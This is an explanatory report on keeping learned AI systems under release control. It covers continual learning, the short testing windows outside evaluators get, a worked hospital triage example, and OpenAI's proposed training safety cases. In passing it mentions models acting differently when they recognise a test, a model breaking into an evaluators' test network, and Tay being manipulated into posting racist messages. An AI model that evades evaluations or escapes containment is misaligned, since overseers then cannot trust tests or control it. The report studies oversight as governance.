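Continual learning could end this trade-off by letting a model stay current on its own. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material damages what the network learned before.

A model with a single weight, *w*, is enough to illustrate it. Suppose its error on an old task is (*w* − 2)² and its error on a new task is (*w* − 6)². After training on the old task, the weight is 2. Training only on the new task moves it to 6, and the error on the old task rises from 0 to 16. The developer can add a penalty for moving away from 2:

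(*w* − 6)² + λ(*w* − 2)².

With λ = 1, the best weight is 4, and the errors on the old and new tasks are both 4. With λ = 3, the best weight is 3, which lowers the old task's error to 1 but raises the new task's error to 9. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) calls this the dilemma between plasticity, which a model needs to learn, and stability, which it needs to remember. Real networks can avoid part of this trade-off because they have many weights. A method called elastic weight consolidation estimates how much each weight mattered to the old task and penalises changes to the important ones, so the others can change freely.

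*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, sorts the classic methods into four groups. The first is penalties like this one. The second is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. The third is gradient-based methods, which change the direction of each update so that it interferes less with earlier tasks. The fourth gives new tasks their own parts of the network. These methods reduce forgetting but do not eliminate it. *CLaaS* (2026), which describes a system that updates a deployed model from feedback on its work, cites evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger models. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), another survey, concludes that fundamental problems remain.

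Developers can avoid forgetting by leaving a model's weights unchanged and storing new knowledge elsewhere. *DYNA* (2026) stores it in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and the links between them, that the model draws on. The weights stay identical to the tested copy, but the system's answers still change as the graph grows.

Large commercial models mostly do not learn from each conversation. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) states that providers update deployed language models centrally, in cycles of weeks to months. Between updates, usually only memory and retrieved text change. Continually updating the weights of a model in use is still mainly a research topic, so there is little evidence about how safe it would be on a large scale.

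Continuous updating would also leave testers without a fixed version to test. If the letter-sorter updated its weights after every letter, it would learn from perhaps 200 more letters during the afternoon testers needed to run their 3,000 tests, and their result would describe a version no longer in use. Testing every version would take 6 million test runs a week for a clinic that receives 2,000 letters a week. The miss rate could also rise over months without any single update causing the rise, much as the STS-41D timing fault grew. The developer could collect the changes and apply them once a month after testing, but each batch would then be an ordinary release. Advance approval can limit how far a continuously updated system may drift, but someone still has to measure the drift.

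Microsoft put its chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users got it to post racist messages. The episode is an early warning about systems that learn from strangers, but it is weaker evidence than its reputation suggests, because users had told Tay to repeat some of the messages.

### Release intervals and testing time

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmark results into one capabilities index. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. These figures measure competition between models. A model works as well after losing the lead as it did before, and the clinic does not need the leading one.

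The pace of new releases explains the pressure on developers. Between GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, OpenAI released eight new numbered versions, including one specialised for coding. That is an average of one every 58 days. Anthropic's Opus models moved at about the same pace, going from 4.5 to 4.8 in 185 days.

Each Shuttle release took 28 months, but the increments overlapped and a new one came out about once a year, so the 28 months aren't directly comparable to these intervals. Testing time is a closer comparison. The Shuttle's main verification tests took eight months, while outside testers of AI models usually get days or weeks.

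miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and only spot-checked them, so single entries may be wrong. All but the last row of the table come from that list. METR is a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do.

| Model | Outside tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
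| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days, the last 7 with updated launch candidates |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. SecureBio's 18 days included 15 business days. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because developing the experiments would have taken too long.

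Companies publish less about their own testing. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, citing the Financial Times, contrasts six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, a 2025 model. METR said it worked on o3 for three weeks, so the reported testing time depends on the tester.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access and information as well as limited time. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the UK institute could not verify GPT-5.5's safeguards in their final configuration, so even a careful test left the released version partly unchecked. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

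Governments can ask for time to test a model before its public release. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted to have its capabilities assessed before the public release in July. Companies can also give testers access earlier. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside groups would work inside the company. Apollo will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo and choose which staff its assessors speak to. Even so, the length of a review under this arrangement does not depend on a launch date.

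### Whether checking can keep pace

A company can test each model for a long time and still release often if the tests overlap, as the Shuttle's did. If it released a model every 58 days and tested each for eight months, it would have about four in testing at any time. It would need more testers, and each model would reach customers months later. A company that did this alone would seldom hold the lead for long, which is why supporters of slower release want the same rule for everyone.

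Faster checks are the alternative, and the SecureBio case is somewhat encouraging. Its testers reported preliminary findings four days after they got access, and they had a corrected model before launch. But they used a benchmark they already had, and new tests take much longer to make. The UK institute spent five months building the network that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into, and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. OpenAI releases two or three models in that time. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and OpenAI saw more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor.

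Settling the question by counting clean releases would take a long time. Six in a row, about a year's worth, would still be consistent with serious faults in nearly 40% of releases. One company would need more than nine years to produce sixty.

Two teams testing the same model separately could estimate how many faults remain much sooner. Suppose the first team finds 20 faults, the second finds 15, and 12 are the same. The second team found 60% of the faults the first team found, so if its 15 are also about 60% of the total, the model has roughly 25 faults, and the teams have found 23 of them. If only three were the same, the estimate would be 100, with 68 still unknown. The estimate is too low when both teams use similar tests and miss the same faults.

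Developers could also plant known faults in several copies of a model and give them to testers who do not know which copies have them. Some testers would get three working days, some three weeks and some three months. Short checks would be adequate if the three-day group found nearly as many faults as the three-month group, including kinds that nobody had a test ready for. If the three-month group found many more, the current schedules would be letting serious faults through.

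## A release procedure worked through for one learned system

A hypothetical hospital receives 4,000 messages a week from patients through its website, about 200 of them urgent. It buys an assistant, built on a supplier's language model, that reads each message and puts the ones it marks urgent at the top of the nurses' list. Nurses still read every message by the end of the next working day, so a mistake delays care but no message goes unread. The hospital wants to claim that the assistant marks fewer than one urgent message in 1,000 as routine.

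### January: the first release

The project team records the baseline, which includes the name of the supplier's dated model snapshot, the full system prompt, the settings, the version of the software that passes messages to the model, and the hospital's triage guidelines, which the model reads with each message. For every file they hold, staff calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. They cannot hash the model's weights, which stay with the supplier.

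The quality department, which does not answer to the project team, prepares the test from messages that patients sent before the assistant existed. Two nurses judge each message separately, and only messages that both call urgent go into the test file, so the claim excludes doubtful cases. If one label in 100 were wrong, the test could not demonstrate a miss rate of one in 1,000. The nurses have to read 60,000 messages, or 15 weeks' worth, to find 3,000 urgent ones.

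The assistant flags all 3,000. As with the clinic's letters, that supports the claim with 95% confidence (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%). A rule that allows no misses has a 26% chance of rejecting even an assistant that misses one message in 10,000. Allowing one miss in about 4,750 messages would support the same claim and reduce that chance to 8%, but collecting the extra messages would take nearly nine more weeks. The department has to choose between these rules before it sees any results.

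The director of nursing, a senior doctor and the patient safety officer form the release board. Any of them can refuse a release, and the project team has no vote. They meet only after the quality department has reported, a rule NASA adopted after STS-29.

### April: one sentence in the prompt

Nurses complain that requests for repeat prescriptions crowd the top of the list. A member of the project team adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat these requests as routine. The team records the old and new text, who made the change and why. The labelled messages and the nurses' reading deadline remain valid, but the January results are for the old prompt.

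Running the 3,000 messages again takes little work because the correct answers are on file. The new version misses two messages, one of them from a patient who had used the last of her insulin that morning. The team rewrites the sentence to exclude medicines that patients cannot safely go without, and the assistant then flags both. This is weak evidence that the new sentence works on other messages, since the team wrote it with those two in mind.

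Fifteen weeks have now passed, and about 3,000 newer urgent messages have arrived. The nurses recorded how urgent each message was as they read it. The quality department has a second nurse check every message that either the first nurse or the assistant rated urgent, without showing her who gave which rating. Messages that both wrongly rated routine aren't checked, so the measured miss rate is slightly too low unless the department also checks a sample of the messages both rated routine. The rewritten prompt passes the test on the new file.

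The board has let the patient safety officer approve wording changes without board approval, provided the new version passes a test set beforehand. The FDA similarly approves plans for changes in advance.

### The cost of weekly releases

If the supplier or the project team changed something every week and no evidence carried over from one release to the next, the hospital would need 52 × 3,000 = 156,000 tests a year. The limit would be the supply of fresh messages, not computing time. The hospital receives only 10,400 urgent messages a year, so it would need 15 years to collect enough for one year of releases. Without carrying evidence over, it can requalify the system on fresh messages about three times a year.

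Comparing two versions takes even more. Suppose version A misses 0.1% of urgent messages and the hospital wants to know whether version B misses 0.2%. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the usual formula gives

(1.645 + 0.842)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 18,500 messages for each version.

Running the same messages through both versions reduces the number needed if the versions tend to miss the same ones. If B misses every message that A misses and an equal number of others, about 6,700 messages are enough. If their misses are unrelated, the number stays near 18,500.

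The hospital could reduce the testing by counting some of the old version's evidence towards the new one. Suppose the board treats each clean test of the old version as worth 90% of a test of the new one. The 3,000 old tests then count as 2,700, so the new version needs 300 fresh messages. The table shows how different assumptions affect a year of weekly releases, and how often a version that misses one urgent message in 200, five times the claimed rate, would pass.

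| Value given to old evidence | Fresh messages per release | Total for the year | Chance that the bad version passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 156,000 | Under one in a million |
| 50% | 1,500 | 79,500 | 0.05% |
| 90% | 300 | 18,300 | 22% |
| 99% | 30 | 4,530 | 86% |

With 10,400 urgent messages a year, the hospital would have only about 145 to test each release after the first, so it would have to give old evidence about 95% of its full weight. A version five times worse than the claim would then pass about half the time. Giving old evidence that much weight is reasonable if the weekly changes are usually harmless, but the insulin sentence also looked harmless. The board decides to make changes only when it has a fresh file of 3,000 messages.

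### August: a fine-tune

Nurses have corrected the assistant 2,400 times, mostly by moving messages down the list. The project team wants to send these corrections to the supplier's fine-tuning service, which returns a new model under a new name. The baseline now also includes the training file, its hash, the training settings and the snapshot that training started from.

A nurse from outside the team audits 300 of the corrections and disagrees with 12. All 12 were made on weekends, when short-staffed nurses had moved messages down to clear the list. An audit of the software or settings would not have found this fault. The team removes every weekend correction, along with any message that also appears in a test file.

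None of the April results carry over, because fine-tuning can change the model's behaviour on any kind of message. The quality department tests the new model on its third file of 3,000. It also tests it on messages in other languages and messages from patients who mention self-harm, although the training file contained few of either. The department has the supplier train a second copy from the same file with a different random seed. Both copies pass. If one had failed, the board would have had reason to distrust the other, since they differ only in the random seed. This time the whole board has to approve the release.

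### December: the supplier's new model

The supplier announces that it will retire the snapshot in 90 days, and the fine-tuned model built on it will become unavailable at the same time. The hospital keeps its labelled messages, its cleaned training file and its pass mark, but none of its test results apply to the replacement. The team also needs to review the prompt, because it wrote the prompt for the old model.

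The team first tries the new model without fine-tuning, and it passes on the fourth file. For the next four weeks, the new model sorts live messages in the background while the nurses use the old version. About 800 urgent messages arrive in that time, too few to estimate a rate of one in 1,000 reliably, but the team finds that the new model often answers too slowly on Monday mornings. The team fixes this with a longer time limit, and the quality department reruns its tests with the new setting.

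The board cannot count on rolling back, because the old snapshot will soon be gone. Before it authorises the release, it has the nurses work for a day with the fallback, a list of messages in order of arrival. A simple program moves up any message containing phrases such as "chest pain". On the morning of the change, a technician compares the hashes of the prompt, settings and guidelines with the approved ones and runs 300 saved messages through the live service.

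### OpenAI's proposed safety cases

The hospital's tests can show how the new model sorts messages, but not whether the supplier trained it carefully, so the board depends on the supplier's own procedures for that. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers write safety cases for frontier reinforcement learning runs. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the approval steps.

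1. Before a run starts or continues, the training team writes the case for it, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another team member writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run.
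4. If someone later finds a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing every affected run takes effect at once. A run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

The leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and this counts in performance reviews. *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that developers should be able to find every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating training data or grading another model's answers. NASA's numbered increments served a similar purpose after STS-126.

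The individual vetoes and the written dissent are strengths. On the Shuttle, NASA turned down its safety panel's request for a failure modes analysis, whereas OpenAI's training team would at least have to answer the objections. But the reviewers and the dissenter all work for the company that wants the run to go ahead. thezvi would extend the veto to the board and technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He calls the full list a good aspiration but doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

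How far the proposal binds OpenAI is less clear. When the company published the guidelines, it was still putting them into practice and expected to revise them. In November OpenAI said that a model must pass a safety review before staff can use it outside research, and another before public release, and that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions. Under the company's 2025 Preparedness Framework, that group only makes recommendations, which OpenAI leaders can approve or reject, subject to oversight by a board committee. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework.

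California law adds some force by requiring a large developer to follow the safety framework it publishes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with that law in mind, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, internal use that risks circumventing oversight. OpenAI published it in May, four months before the guidelines, so they gain legal force through it only if the company adds them. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigns against OpenAI's restructuring, argues that state attorneys general had already secured commitments about this kind of decision, such as how soon to resume training after an incident. California sued the company in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

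Transluce, one of the four outside groups now working with OpenAI, will receive safety-case documentation for its review of the company's alignment tests. But according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. For now, OpenAI's commitment to the guidelines is mainly voluntary. A hospital that wants a stronger commitment has to put it in the contract, for example by requiring notice of every change and a written account of what the supplier tested.

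### Signatures, parts lists and repeatable training

Some tools can already do part of what the Shuttle's controls did. A developer that distributes its weights can sign them by calculating a hash of each file and signing the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that nobody has altered the files. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a model-signing tool in April 2025. A signature identifies the files the developer approved, but does not measure how well the model works. The hospital cannot check the signature because it never receives the files.

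A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. CycloneDX and SPDX, two widely used formats for software, both have fields for models and data sets. With a list for each release, the hospital could confirm that April's version differed from January's only in its prompt. However, the list omits anything people don't enter, and the supplier of a closed model may disclose little beyond the model's name.

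Reproducible training would allow an equivalent of IBM's independent build. Two teams would start from the same data, code and random seed, train the model separately and compare the weights bit for bit. A mismatch would expose a wrong data file or a missing setting. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got identical models this way on ordinary processors but not on graphics processors. Deterministic settings can fix this for small models on identical hardware, but they usually slow training. For a frontier model, the second run would cost as much as the first.

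| Shuttle control | Nearest counterpart | Developer with the weights | Customer of a hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Dated snapshot and bill of materials | Existing | Partial: the supplier's part is only a name |
| Control board | Release board with vetoes | Partial: the members are usually company staff | Partial: it can refuse a new version but cannot keep the old one |
| Independent rebuild | Second training run, compared bit for bit | Missing for large models | Missing |
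| Data audit | Independent review of training data, prompts and settings | Partial: too much data for people to read | Partial: covers only the customer's own data |
| Final comparison | Signature check on the weights, hash check on the other files | Existing | Partial: covers prompts and settings, not weights |

The hospital could close some of the gaps in the last column by running an open model on its own computers. It could then check the signature, keep the old version for as long as it liked and compare every file on the morning of a release. But it would need its own staff to run the servers and fix security faults, and the model might sort messages less well than the supplier's.
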